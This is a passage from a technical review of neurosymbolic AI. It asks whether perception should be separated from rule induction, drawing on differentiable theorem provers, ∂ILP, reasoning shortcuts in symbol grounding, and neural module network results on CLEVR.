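If two grids have the same description but need different outputs, the reasoner cannot tell them apart and must get at least one wrong. For example, suppose that perception captures the size and position of each shape in a Bongard problem but not the direction of its "neck". A drawing with a horizontal neck and one with a vertical neck can then have identical descriptions. If grids with the same description always need the same output, a rule can assign the correct output to each description.

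A description made without knowledge of the task has to be sufficient for every rule that might come up. If one of those rules is "rotate the whole grid by a quarter turn", the description has to determine every cell of the grid, because two different grids always have different rotations.

Passing on the whole grid meets that condition, but it doesn't make the rule any easier to find. Adding a list of objects helps with rules about those objects, and the reasoner can regroup the cells for other rules. But regrouping is perception inside the rule search, and it brings back some of the candidates that the object list was supposed to remove. The critics' argument is therefore best understood as one about search effort, because a general description can contain enough information for any rule but is unlikely to make every rule easy to find.

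### Small errors add up

Perception also has to be reliable over a whole task. A task with three demonstrations and one test input contains seven grids. If perception describes each grid correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. At 99% per grid, this rises to 93%. For the twelve drawings of a Bongard problem, the figures are 54% and 89%.

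More demonstrations narrow the choice of rules, but they also create more chances for perception errors. Five demonstrations and a test input make eleven grids, and a solver that reads each grid correctly 95% of the time will read all eleven correctly only 57% of the time. The solver could tolerate errors by accepting a rule that fits most of the demonstrations, but it would then also accept more wrong rules.

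These figures are only a guide, since some errors do no harm. A misread object may play no part in the rule, and a module that always calls red "orange" may still support the right rule if it also draws "orange" as red. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. ARC gives the colour of each cell exactly, so most perceptual errors there come from grouping, and a module that wrongly joins objects touching only at their corners will do so in every grid where this occurs. For the same average accuracy, this concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. More tasks are then free of errors, but extra demonstrations of the same kind don't help with the rest.

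### Can separation be repaired?

One remedy is to produce several descriptions of each grid. Perception could list the objects twice, once treating cells that touch only at a corner as connected and once treating them as separate, and the reasoner could look for a rule using each list. This is still strict separation, because each description depends only on its own grid and the reasoner chooses among them afterwards.

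The difficulty is the number of descriptions. Three yes-or-no choices (whether corners join, whether an object can have several colours, and whether the most common colour is background) give 8 descriptions, and ten such choices give 1,024. This assumes that the same choices apply throughout a task. If a solver could choose one of the 8 separately for each of seven grids, there would be about two million combinations. More descriptions also allow more wrong rules to fit the demonstrations. When the right-hand output is correct, "largest, with corners separate" and "smallest, with corners joined" both fit the single demonstration. A second demonstration with well-spaced blocks eliminates the "smallest" rule, and the solver still has the right rule available, unlike a solver with a fixed grouping.

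Another remedy is feedback, where the reasoner triggers a new description from perception if no rule fits. This is close to what PHINEAS does, and the prongs example suggests how it might work with images. Feedback isn't strict separation, because the new description depends on other grids and on the rules that failed. But it keeps some of the practical advantages, since the two parts remain distinct and an engineer can inspect each description that passes between them. It also differs from joint training, because the description changes while the system is solving a single task.

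Feedback works only if something goes visibly wrong. In the example with the grey squares, a bad grouping produces a rule that fits, so there is no failure to report. And when no rule fits, the solver can't easily tell whether the perception step was wrong or the DSL lacks an operation the rule needs.

A third option is to compute properties only when a candidate rule needs them. Perception provides a set of functions, such as "count the holes" or "is this shape symmetrical?", and the reasoner chooses which to run. This can avoid a lot of computation. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, so checking 20 possible relations for each pair would produce 1,800 facts per grid, and most rules need very few of them. Perception can also report only what it can measure, such as one block touching another, and leave guesses about a block's role to the reasoner.

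If the functions come from a fixed list, this is close to strict separation, because perception could compute all the answers in advance and give the reasoner the same information, though this would take more computation. That is no longer true when the reasoner can write new functions, as a language model can in Python. It might write a test for which way a shape's neck points, which nobody had thought to include. No list prepared in advance could cover every such test, so deciding what to look for becomes part of the search for the rule.

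## What do differentiable theorem provers show?

Das and colleagues cite two differentiable theorem provers as support for separating perception from rule induction. A theorem prover works out whether a statement follows from known facts and rules. In an ordinary prover, each step either succeeds or fails, and a person has to write the rules. A differentiable prover scores each step between 0 and 1, so it can learn rules by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its numbers in the direction that reduces the error. How strongly these provers support separation depends mainly on where their facts come from.

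### Neural theorem provers

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, started from backward chaining, the method behind the programming language Prolog. The prover takes the statement it has to prove, looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, and then tries to prove the conditions of that rule. One of their examples is about the Simpson family:

```
grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)
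```

This means that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. An ordinary prover needs the names to match exactly, so it can't use this rule to answer a question about "grandpaOf". A neural theorem prover gives every name a vector (a list of numbers) and scores the match between two names by the distance between their vectors:

match(a, b) = exp(−distance(a, b)).

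Identical names score 1, and distant ones score close to 0. A variable such as X matches anything with a score of 1. A proof's score is the lowest match score in it, and a statement's score is the score of its best proof.

Suppose the prover knows the rule above and two facts, fatherOf(Abe, Homer) and fatherOf(Homer, Bart), and has to prove grandpaOf(Abe, Bart). With made-up distances, the proof goes like this:

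| Step | Names that differ | Distance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the question to the rule's conclusion | grandpaOf, grandfatherOf | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Prove fatherOf(Abe, Z) from fatherOf(Abe, Homer), so Z is Homer | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prove parentOf(Homer, Bart) from fatherOf(Homer, Bart) | parentOf, fatherOf | 0.4 | 0.67 |

This proof scores 0.67, its lowest match. The prover also tries to match the question directly to the fact fatherOf(Homer, Bart). If grandpaOf and fatherOf are 0.9 apart (a match of 0.41) and Abe and Homer are 1.2 apart (a match of 0.30), this second proof scores 0.30. As long as Bart is at least as far from Homer as Abe is, no other proof scores higher than 0.30, so the statement scores 0.67.

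In training, a known fact is hidden and the prover searches for a proof of it from everything else, with a target score of 1. The target is 0 for false statements, which are made by replacing the people in a true one. The score depends only on the weakest match in the best proof, so a training step on grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) would move parentOf and fatherOf closer together and leave the other vectors unchanged.

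The prover can also learn the rule itself. The user supplies a template such as

```
r(X, Y) :- s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)
```

in which r, s and t are vectors that don't yet belong to any name. Training moves them until the rule helps to prove true statements and not false ones. Afterwards, Rocktäschel and Riedel look up the nearest known name for each vector. If r has ended up next to grandfatherOf, s next to fatherOf and t next to parentOf, the prover has found the grandfather rule. But the user decided in advance that the rule would have two conditions and that a shared person would link them.

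Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover on four collections of facts. One lists 244 countries with their neighbours and regions, and the prover has to work out the region of 20 test countries. In the hardest of three versions of this task, it has to reason from a neighbour's neighbour. There the prover scored 57 out of 100, against 48 for ComplEx, a network that scores each fact directly from its vectors. In the easiest version, the prover scored 91 and ComplEx 99. Rocktäschel and Riedel concede that the prover doesn't work particularly well alone. Training it jointly with ComplEx gave the best results on most tasks, and the combined model recovered the rules needed for all three country tasks. One of these rules places a country in the same region as its neighbour, which is often but not always correct.

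The main limit is the amount of computation required. An ordinary prover stops working on a proof as soon as two names differ. Soft matches almost never fail completely, so a neural prover has to follow nearly every possible proof to the end. The country data contain 1,158 facts. Trying every fact for each condition gives about 1.3 million combinations for a rule with two conditions and 1.6 billion for a rule with three. Rocktäschel and Riedel reduced this number by dropping unpromising proofs, but they left larger collections as an open problem. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) reduces the work further by training a module to generate a few suitable rules for each goal, instead of trying every rule.

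### Differentiable inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming takes background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and looks for rules that derive all the positive examples from the facts and none of the negative ones. This is close to an abstraction task. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduces a differentiable version, ∂ILP.

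In one of their small examples, the facts say that p holds between a and b, b and c, and c and d. One can read p as "is a parent of". The examples show that q holds between a and each of the other three, between b and both c and d, and between c and d, so q is "is an ancestor of". ∂ILP first writes out every clause (if-then rule) that fits its templates. Here the templates allow 8 candidates for the first clause of the definition and 58 for the second, or 464 pairs. The right pair is

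```
q(X, Y) :- p(X, Y)
q(X, Y) :- p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)
```

∂ILP gives each pair a weight and turns the weights into probabilities. It applies all the pairs to the facts at once, mixes their conclusions in proportion to these probabilities, and repeats this a fixed number of times. With the right pair, one step of inference finds the parents, two steps add the grandparents, and three add the great-grandparent. Gradient descent then raises the weights of pairs whose conclusions agree with the examples. In a successful run, nearly all the weight ends up on one pair, which a person can read as a program.

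Facts can be uncertain too. If ∂ILP starts with a value of 0.9 for Abe being Homer's father and 0.8 for Homer being Bart's parent, the grandfather rule multiplies the two to give 0.72 for Abe being Bart's grandfather. A neural theorem prover would take the minimum, 0.8. ∂ILP combines an old value x with a new value y as x + y − xy, so applying the same rule to the same facts a second time raises 0.72 to 0.92 without any new evidence. Evans and Grefenstette interpret these values as probabilities, but repeated steps can make them too high when perception is uncertain.

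∂ILP solved all 20 of its symbolic tasks, which covered arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. Metagol, a leading symbolic system, solved 17 and got stuck in a loop on the others, though the two systems use different templates. In the hardest task, ∂ILP learned which numbers are multiples of three from the numbers 0 to 6 alone, and its rule works for numbers of any size. From 200 random starting points, ∂ILP found a correct program every time on 11 of the tasks but only 10% of the time on multiples of three. A low success rate matters less because the error on the training examples shows which runs worked, and at a 10% success rate, 100 runs will almost certainly include a good one.

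Evans and Grefenstette also tested ∂ILP with mislabeled examples, moving a fraction of the positive examples to the negative set and vice versa. A traditional system can't find the intended rule after even one such mistake, because it must fit every example. With 10% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP's error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks. At 20%, it was small on some tasks and substantial on others.

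This tolerance would be useful in a solver whose perception makes mistakes, but the test is only partly relevant. It corrupts the labels and leaves the background facts intact, whereas a perception error would corrupt the facts. An ARC task also has only a few demonstrations, so one bad demonstration out of three is already a 33% error rate.

### Learning rules about images

∂ILP's image tests come closer to separating perception from rule induction. Evans and Grefenstette trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, then froze it and passed its output to ∂ILP as probabilities, such as 0.8 for "this is a 2" and 0.1 for "this is a 4". ∂ILP then had to find a rule from labelled examples. In one task, the label indicates whether the left digit is smaller than the right one. ∂ILP also received the order of the numbers as background facts (1 follows 0, 2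 follows 1, and so on), and it found a correct definition of "less than".

This separates perception from rule induction in a fairly strict sense, and the system has to find the rule. It also generalised well to digit pairs that Evans and Grefenstette removed from training. For example, training might never include a 2 next to a 4. ∂ILP kept working when they removed 70% of the pairs, because it could reason from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. A small conventional network got steadily worse as they removed more.

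But the conventional network received its input from the same frozen digit classifier. Both systems therefore had separate perception, and the experiment compares two ways of learning a rule from the classifier's output. ∂ILP was also given the order of the numbers, which the other network had to learn from examples. So the result supports using a restricted rule language and good background knowledge, but it doesn't test whether separate perception works better than perception trained together with the rule.

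### How large a rule can ∂ILP find?

∂ILP restricts its rules to keep the search manageable. Every clause has exactly two conditions, and every relation has exactly two clauses. Longer rules are possible if the system invents intermediate relations, but each of these needs a template and adds to the search. A relation can also involve at most two things, so ∂ILP can't directly state that one block lies between two others. Nor can its clauses mention particular things such as the colour red. If a rule depends on redness, somebody again has to foresee this and supply "is red" as a background relation.

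Memory is the main reason for these restrictions. One part of the calculation alone stores

3 × (possible statements) × (objects) × (clause pairs)

numbers. Take the ancestor example, with its two relations and 464 clause pairs. With three objects there are 19 possible statements, counting one that is always false, and the formula gives about 79,000 numbers. If the objects were instead the 100 cells of a 10×10 grid, there would be 20,001 statements and about 2.8 billion numbers. This is a good argument for describing a grid as a few objects before looking for a rule, at least with this kind of rule learner.

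Evans and Grefenstette consider the need for templates the main weakness of systems like theirs. They tried going through all templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this took a huge amount of computation. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a later system, dNL-ILP, that learns the contents of rules directly instead of searching through the clauses that a restrictive template allows.

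### Which systems both perceive and find the rule?

Neural theorem provers and ∂ILP's 20 symbolic tasks start from facts like fatherOf(Abe, Homer). Someone has already identified Abe and Homer as separate people and chosen fatherhood as a relation worth recording. In the notation used earlier, the prover receives *p(x)* and looks for *r*. The soft matching in a neural theorem prover only compares names with each other, though it may look a little like perception. These experiments therefore show rule induction after perception is done, and they can't show whether perception should be separate.

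DeepProbLog has the opposite gap, since its digit-addition task starts from images but supplies the rule. *DeepProbLog* (2018) explains that the logic program treats the network's output, such as "this image shows a 3", like any other uncertain fact. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares it with an ordinary network that takes both images as input and predicts the total. DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher accuracy, though not by a huge margin with 30,000 training examples. The paper explains that the ordinary network has to handle 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. DeepProbLog has that advantage because it is told that the answer is a sum. The same paper reports separate experiments on program induction.

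The Apperception Engine, described in *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), does find its rules. It takes a sequence of sensor readings and constructs a theory that explains how they change, without labels or instructions about what to predict. The theory has to reproduce the readings and satisfy general conditions of unity, which stop it from being a list of unconnected facts. The engine can predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones and fill in missing ones. It clearly outperformed neural networks on simple tunes, scenes where one thing hides another, and the sequence puzzles found in intelligence tests. It works from each sequence alone, so it has to generalise from very little data, as an ARC solver does. In these tests, however, the readings were already discrete symbols, so the engine didn't have to decide what an image contained.

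Finding such theories takes a lot of search. According to *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), the engine can construct much larger programs than the best existing systems for inductive logic programming, but harder problems will need better search techniques.

Two systems from 2026 learn both the symbols and the rules. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, note that most differentiable rule learners still depend on symbolic data. Their system clusters similar raw inputs without feature labels, and a differentiable rule learner then treats the clusters as symbols. They report that it learns general rules from time series and images. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents γILP, which also clusters encoded images and learns rules about them. It works on Kandinsky patterns, which are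 arrangements of simple coloured shapes, and a person can interpret a relation it invents by looking at the images the relation applies to. Longer rules and rules that use spatial information are still future work for γILP, and many ARC tasks need both.

| System and task | Input | Where the symbols come from | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural theorem provers | Facts | Given | Found, from templates |
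| ∂ILP, symbolic tasks | Facts | Given | Found, from templates |
| ∂ILP, main digit tests | Images | A classifier trained beforehand | Found, from templates |
| DeepProbLog, digit addition | Images | A classifier trained on the sums | Given |
| Apperception Engine, 2019 | Sensor readings | Given | Found |
| γILP | Images | Clusters | Found |

### Reasoning shortcuts

When the digits are unlabeled, as in DeepProbLog's addition task, a network can learn a reasoning shortcut, which gives right answers from wrong symbols. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review studies of this problem going back to 2023, including several of their own, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

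The simplest example uses XOR, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose each input consists of two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the only label is the XOR of the two. One shared classifier reads both images. If it treats all images of the same bit alike, there are just four ways it can read them:

| How the classifier reads the images | Answer for 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Fits? |
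|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Both as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Two readings of the images fit the data, and one of them is wrong about every image. Both fit because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere never changes whether two bits differ. More data would not help, because the table already covers all four possible inputs.

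Applying the same classifier to each image separately cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. A network that takes both images together can assign any of the four pairs of bits to each of the four inputs, which allows 4⁴ = 256 readings. Two pairs give the answer 0 and two give the answer 1, so two pairs are acceptable for each input. That makes 2⁴ = 16 readings that fit, of which 15 are wrong.

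Marconato and colleagues also discuss a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still make every stopping decision correctly in training. But if the same network were used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Even in the car, its explanations would be misleading, because they would include a red light where there is only a pedestrian.

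*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of confusion from cases where the network satisfies the rule trivially. Reading every image as 0, as in the earlier three-image example, is trivial, but the XOR swap is not, because the network distinguishes the two bits and only gets their names wrong.

### What happens when the rule is unknown?

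Studies of reasoning shortcuts mostly assume that the rule is known, but in an abstraction task the solver has to find it. This gives the solver another way to misread its inputs and still answer correctly. Suppose the label is 1 only when both bits are 1, and a system reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the programmers fix the rule, the system gives the wrong answer for two 0s because it reads them as two 1s. If the system can choose its own rule, it can learn "both bits are 0" instead, and every answer is right because the two mistakes cancel out.

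Evans and Grefenstette saw this happen in a further experiment, where ∂ILP learned how to turn the digit network's last hidden layer into symbols while it was learning the rule. When the task was to recognise which number comes just before another, the system mapped each digit *n* to 9 − *n*. This turned counting down into counting up, so the system could use the "comes next" relation it already had. In another task, recognising zeros, it blurred all the other digits together because the task didn't require telling them apart.

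Such a relabelling is harmless as long as the system uses its symbols only with the rule it learned alongside them. It becomes a problem when another rule uses the same symbols, as in the ambulance example, or when an engineer inspects the scene description to find the cause of an error. A solver that uses one perception module for many puzzles can run into the first problem because it uses the same symbols with many rules, but each additional puzzle is also another chance to expose a wrong reading.

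### When are shortcuts impossible?

If the label is the sum of the two bits instead of their XOR, the swapped reading fails because it gives 2 for a pair of 0s. Marconato and colleagues describe a general version of this test, which applies the rule to the same symbol in every position, as in 0, 0 or 1, 1. If every symbol produces a different answer, and one shared classifier reads each image separately, a classifier with no errors in its answers must have learned the right symbols. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. XOR fails because it gives 0 for both 0, 0 and 1, 1.

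The guarantee is weaker when answers are only nearly perfect. For a rule with two inputs, the bound on the symbol error shrinks with the square root of the answer error, so making the answers 100 times more accurate improves the bound only tenfold. The training data must also cover enough cases. Marconato and colleagues give an example with just two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If a shared classifier can read each of the four shapes as any digit from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible readings. One can count how many of them fit various sets of labels:

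| Training labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The same sums, and the products 20 and 6 | 4 |
| The same sums, and also 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues write that using products as well as sums leaves only the correct reading. This is wrong because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. A classifier that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20. Including the pair 5 and 3 would fix this, since only the correct reading then gives 8.

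Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impossible. Marconato and colleagues describe countrss, a tool that estimates their number before anyone trains a network, using only the rule and the combinations of symbols in the training data. If the count is zero, any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right symbols, provided that the system can't improve its fit by spreading probability across different readings. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

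*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of changes that removes them are also hard. Checking that no two symbols can trade places is not enough to rule out shortcuts. The paper constructs a case where every such swap fails but a longer cycle, in which several symbols each take the name of the next, still fits.

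### How common are shortcuts, and what do the remedies cost?

Shortcuts are common in benchmarks. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) measured how well DeepProbLog learned its symbols, using the F1 score, which is 100% when a classifier finds every instance of a symbol and raises no false alarms. DeepProbLog scored 4% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and 25% on Kand-Logic, a task with simple coloured shapes. When the system was given one labelled example of each symbol and trained to classify new images by their similarity to these examples, its scores rose to 96% and 94%.

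That is a large improvement from very few labels. In the XOR task, a single labelled 0 would rule out the swap if the classifier treats all 0s alike. The method assumes that images with the same meaning form a clear cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for something like "the object that blocks the path".

Labelling the symbols in every training image is more direct but takes more work. In the worst case, a network that looks at the whole scene at once needs labels for every possible combination of symbols, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. A large pretrained model could reduce this work by supplying the labels, but such models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

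Other remedies need no labels for the symbols. One makes the network reconstruct each image from its symbols, which penalises it for giving different digits the same symbol. This can't detect swapped symbols, because different digits still get different symbols. Another rewards the network for using all its symbols about equally often. This is easy and takes little compute, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. Engineers can also make the rule stricter if there is a sensible constraint to add, but in digit addition any change to the rule would make it a different operation.

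Harder images remain a problem. Marconato and colleagues compare how well ten remedies work on several benchmarks. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving task, which uses real dashcam images. None of the four, which included full labelling and the labelled-example method, prevented all the shortcuts, though *Right for the Right Reasons* reports a significant improvement on that task.

An engineer who can't remove the shortcuts may still be able to detect them, for example by training several copies of the system and comparing their symbols. If there are many shortcuts, the copies will probably learn different ones and disagree about what an image contains, even though they give the same answers. But agreement doesn't prove that the symbols are right, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

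### Do the provers support separation?

Das and colleagues cite Rocktäschel and Riedel, Evans and Grefenstette, and work on neural module networks and program induction for two claims. The first is that restricting the possible rules improves generalisation to new cases. ∂ILP supports this well, since it learned "less than" with 70% of the digit pairs missing and learned multiples of three from seven numbers. The second is that these works "collectively support architectures that separate perception from rule induction". The provers are weak evidence for this because neural theorem provers do no perception, and neither does ∂ILP in its 20 symbolic tasks.

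The digit tests show that a frozen classifier and a rule learner can work together when the images are easy and the classifier is already trained on the right ten categories. This is a real but modest success for separation. Evans and Grefenstette didn't compare this setup with a system that learned perception and rules together from the start. They also saw the frozen classifier as a limitation and hoped to train both parts jointly in future.

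Research on shortcuts offers a better argument for separation, although Das and colleagues don't use it. When a perception module is trained on its own labels, swapping 0 and 1 counts as an error even if the final answers stay the same. But this benefit comes from labelling the symbols, and a jointly trained system can use such labels too, as DeepProbLog did when it received one labelled example of each symbol.

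## What do neural module networks show?

Das and colleagues also cite neural module networks to support separating perception from rule induction. These networks answer questions about images. For each question, the system assembles a new network from small reusable ones called modules, so "Where is the dog?" and "What colour is the dog?" can share the module that finds dogs.

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design with five types of module. Most work on heat maps, which mark the relevant regions of the image.

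| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | Image | Heat map | attend[red] marks red regions |
| re-attend | Heat map | Heat map | re-attend[above] moves the marks upward |
| combine | Two heat maps | Heat map | combine[and] keeps regions marked in both |
| classify | Image and heat map | Label | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
| measure | Heat map | Label | measure[is] answers whether anything is marked |

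A standard grammar parser determines which modules a question needs and how to connect them. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

```
measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

The attend modules mark the red shapes and the circles, and re-attend moves the circles' marks upward. The combine module keeps any overlap between the moved marks and the red shapes, and measure outputs "yes" if there is any. All the modules are trained together on images, questions and answers, so attend[red] needs no labels showing which regions are red. On a dataset of simple shapes, Andreas and colleagues connected only 8 specific modules in 164 different ways.

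### One question, step by step

Most later work used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It has 70,000 training images and about 700,000 training questions, each with a program that computes the answer. Suppose a scene contains a large brown cube (A), a small red cube (B), a large blue cube (C) and a large green cylinder (D). The question is "What colour is the other cube that is as big as the brown one?" Leaving out steps that only check that a single object remains, the program runs like this:

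| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | A, B, C, D |
| filter_color[brown] | A |
| filter_shape[cube] | A |
| same_size | C, D |
| filter_shape[cube] | C |
| query_color | blue |

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that passes lists of objects from step to step, as in the table. In a module network, each function is a small network that passes on a heat map or a larger block of numbers. These numbers don't have to represent the objects in the table.

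The program comes from the wording of the question, so the system doesn't have to find a rule. This would become an abstraction task if the solver saw no question, only a few scenes and their answers, such as "blue", "red" and "blue". The solver would then have to discover that the answer is always the colour of the cube that matches the brown cube in size. Module networks do learn from examples, but they learn what phrases like "same size" mean in every question rather than a new rule for each problem.

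Neural module networks don't separate perception either. The attend[red] module processes the image directly, and it runs only if the question mentions red. Andreas and colleagues also added a network that takes only the question as input, which can predict that a bear is brown when the image provides little information.

### How did the systems compare on CLEVR?

The original parser failed on CLEVR's complex questions. It was also a separate stage, so the system could not learn end to end (*Visual question answering*, a 2025 survey). In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to translate questions into programs.

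Yi and colleagues went further with NS-VQA. One network turns the image into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position, and another turns the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the list. This is strict separation, since the code never receives the image. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes NS-CL, which also uses hand-written operations but learns what "red" and "cube" look like from the answers to questions. This is joint training.

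Three competing systems use no explicit program. A relation network compares every pair of image regions. FiLM uses the question to adjust the features inside a vision network. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduces MAC, which works in 12 steps, each focusing on some words of the question and some regions of the image. The table gives accuracy as a percentage; people score 92.6%.

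| System | Explicit program | Labels beyond questions and answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original module network | Yes | 700,000 programs | 72.1 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Yes | 9,000 programs | 88.6 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Yes | 18,000 programs | 95.4 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Yes | 700,000 programs | 96.9 |
| NS-VQA | Yes | 270 programs, 4,000 fully labelled images | 99.8 |
| NS-CL | Yes | Boxes around objects in 4,000 images | 98.9 |
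| Relation network | No | None | 95.5 |
| FiLM | No | None | 97.7 |
| MAC | No | None | 98.9 |

MAC matches NS-CL and beats every version of the system from Johnson and colleagues. NS-VQA leads by less than one point, and it learned from complete descriptions of 4,000 scenes. With 90 programs instead of 270, it scores only 74.4%. Mao and colleagues say NS-CL needs no image annotations, but they first trained its object detector on images with labelled boxes. These accuracies give little reason to prefer either approach.

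Data efficiency is a stronger argument for explicit programs. With a tenth of the training images, NS-CL still reaches 98.9% accuracy, while MAC falls to 67.3%. Hudson and Manning report 85.5% for MAC, but they kept a tenth of the questions rather than a tenth of the images. If each image has ten questions, a random tenth of the questions still covers about 46,000 images, compared with 7,000 in the first comparison.

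NS-CL's advantage is large on either figure, but part of it comes from the operations for filtering, comparing and counting, which Mao and colleagues programmed in and MAC has to learn. They credit the system's efficiency to these built-in operations. When they gave MAC features of the separate objects instead of the whole image, its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 79.5% with all the data, and from 67.3% to 51.2% with a tenth of it. They attribute the drop to MAC's architecture. This suggests that a list of objects helps only if the reasoner can make good use of it.

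Hand-written operations are also a limitation. Johnson and colleagues collected questions that people wrote about CLEVR images. After further training on these questions, MAC scores 81.5% and FiLM 75.9%, while NS-VQA reaches at most 67.8%. Johnson and colleagues' own system could not express the right program for a question about the colour of the object with a unique shape, because it had no module for finding unique shapes.

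### What happens when shapes change colour?

A version of CLEVR called CoGenT tests models on new combinations of shape and colour. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colours.

NS-VQA scores 99.8% on the familiar combinations but 63.9% on the new ones, below FiLM (78.8%) and the system from Johnson and colleagues (73.7%). Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the perception network, which had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. When they trained a separate shape classifier on greyscale images, accuracy on the new combinations rose to 98.4%, without any training images from the new set. This repair relied on people who knew that colour should not matter. Separating perception made the fault easier to locate and repair, but did not protect the system from the misleading correlation.

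NS-CL reaches 98.9% on the new combinations, but Mao and colleagues trained its attribute networks beforehand and froze them. They report that learning the concepts directly from the first set leads to the same confusion of shape with colour.

### Why do some module networks generalise?

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, studied this with SQOOP, a dataset of simple questions about images, such as "Is A left of B?" With 36 letters and digits and four spatial relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character on the left of a question is paired with only one on the right during training. The network therefore trains on 144 questions, with about a million images in all, and is tested on the other 4,896.

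They connected three modules in two ways:

```
Tree:    left_of(find_A(image), find_B(image))
Chain:   left_of(find_B(find_A(image)))
```

The tree made almost no errors, while the chain did barely better than guessing. MAC was wrong 14% of the time and FiLM 35%. The chain failed even when each character was paired with 18 others in training, although it learned the task easily when training included every pair.

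Both layouts use the same kind of module, so dividing a network into modules is not enough. In the tree, each character has its own search, and the last module can learn to compare positions regardless of which characters occupy them. In the chain, the search for B starts from a result that already depends on A. The tree gives some support for separation because it finds the objects and compares them in distinct steps, although the question specifies which objects to find.

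The researchers chose the tree because they knew the task. When they let the system choose between the layouts, its success depended heavily on the probability it initially gave the tree. In the hardest version, a system that started at 10% stayed with the chain and generalised badly. Starting from 50%, systems with one type of module settled on the tree, while those with another never settled but still had an error rate of only 1.6%. A harder task would have far more than two possible layouts, so 10% is a generous starting probability for the right one. End-to-end models can sometimes find a good solution by themselves, as in 3 of 15 MAC runs, which had error rates of only about 0.5%.

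### New combinations of familiar phrases

The network that writes the programs can fail on questions longer than those it was trained on. Johnson and colleagues trained their system on short questions, and its accuracy fell from 95.9% on short questions to 55.3% on long ones. A simpler network without programs got 64.3% on the long questions. The failed programs tended to refer to the right objects but end too soon.

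NS-CL seems to do much better, scoring 98.8% on larger scenes and more complex questions after training on small scenes and simple questions. But Mao and colleagues had already trained the program writer on the full set of questions, so the result mainly concerns perception and program execution. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still presents it as evidence of generalisation.

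Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, tested new combinations of phrases directly. CLEVR has questions that compare two objects, and it has phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", but it never puts such a phrase in a comparison question. CLOSURE contains seven kinds of question with new combinations like this one. The images are of the same kind as before, so unfamiliar objects can't explain a drop in accuracy. Three of the tests join conditions with "and" or "or", and averaging the results separately for these three gives the following accuracies, in per cent:

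| System | Four tests without "and" or "or" | Three tests with them |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 72 | 37 |
| MAC | 77 | 70 |
| NS-VQA | 97 | 51 |
| Older modules, correct programs supplied | 90 | 53 |
| New modules, correct programs supplied | 99 | 89 |
| New modules, programs written by the system | 96 | 48 |

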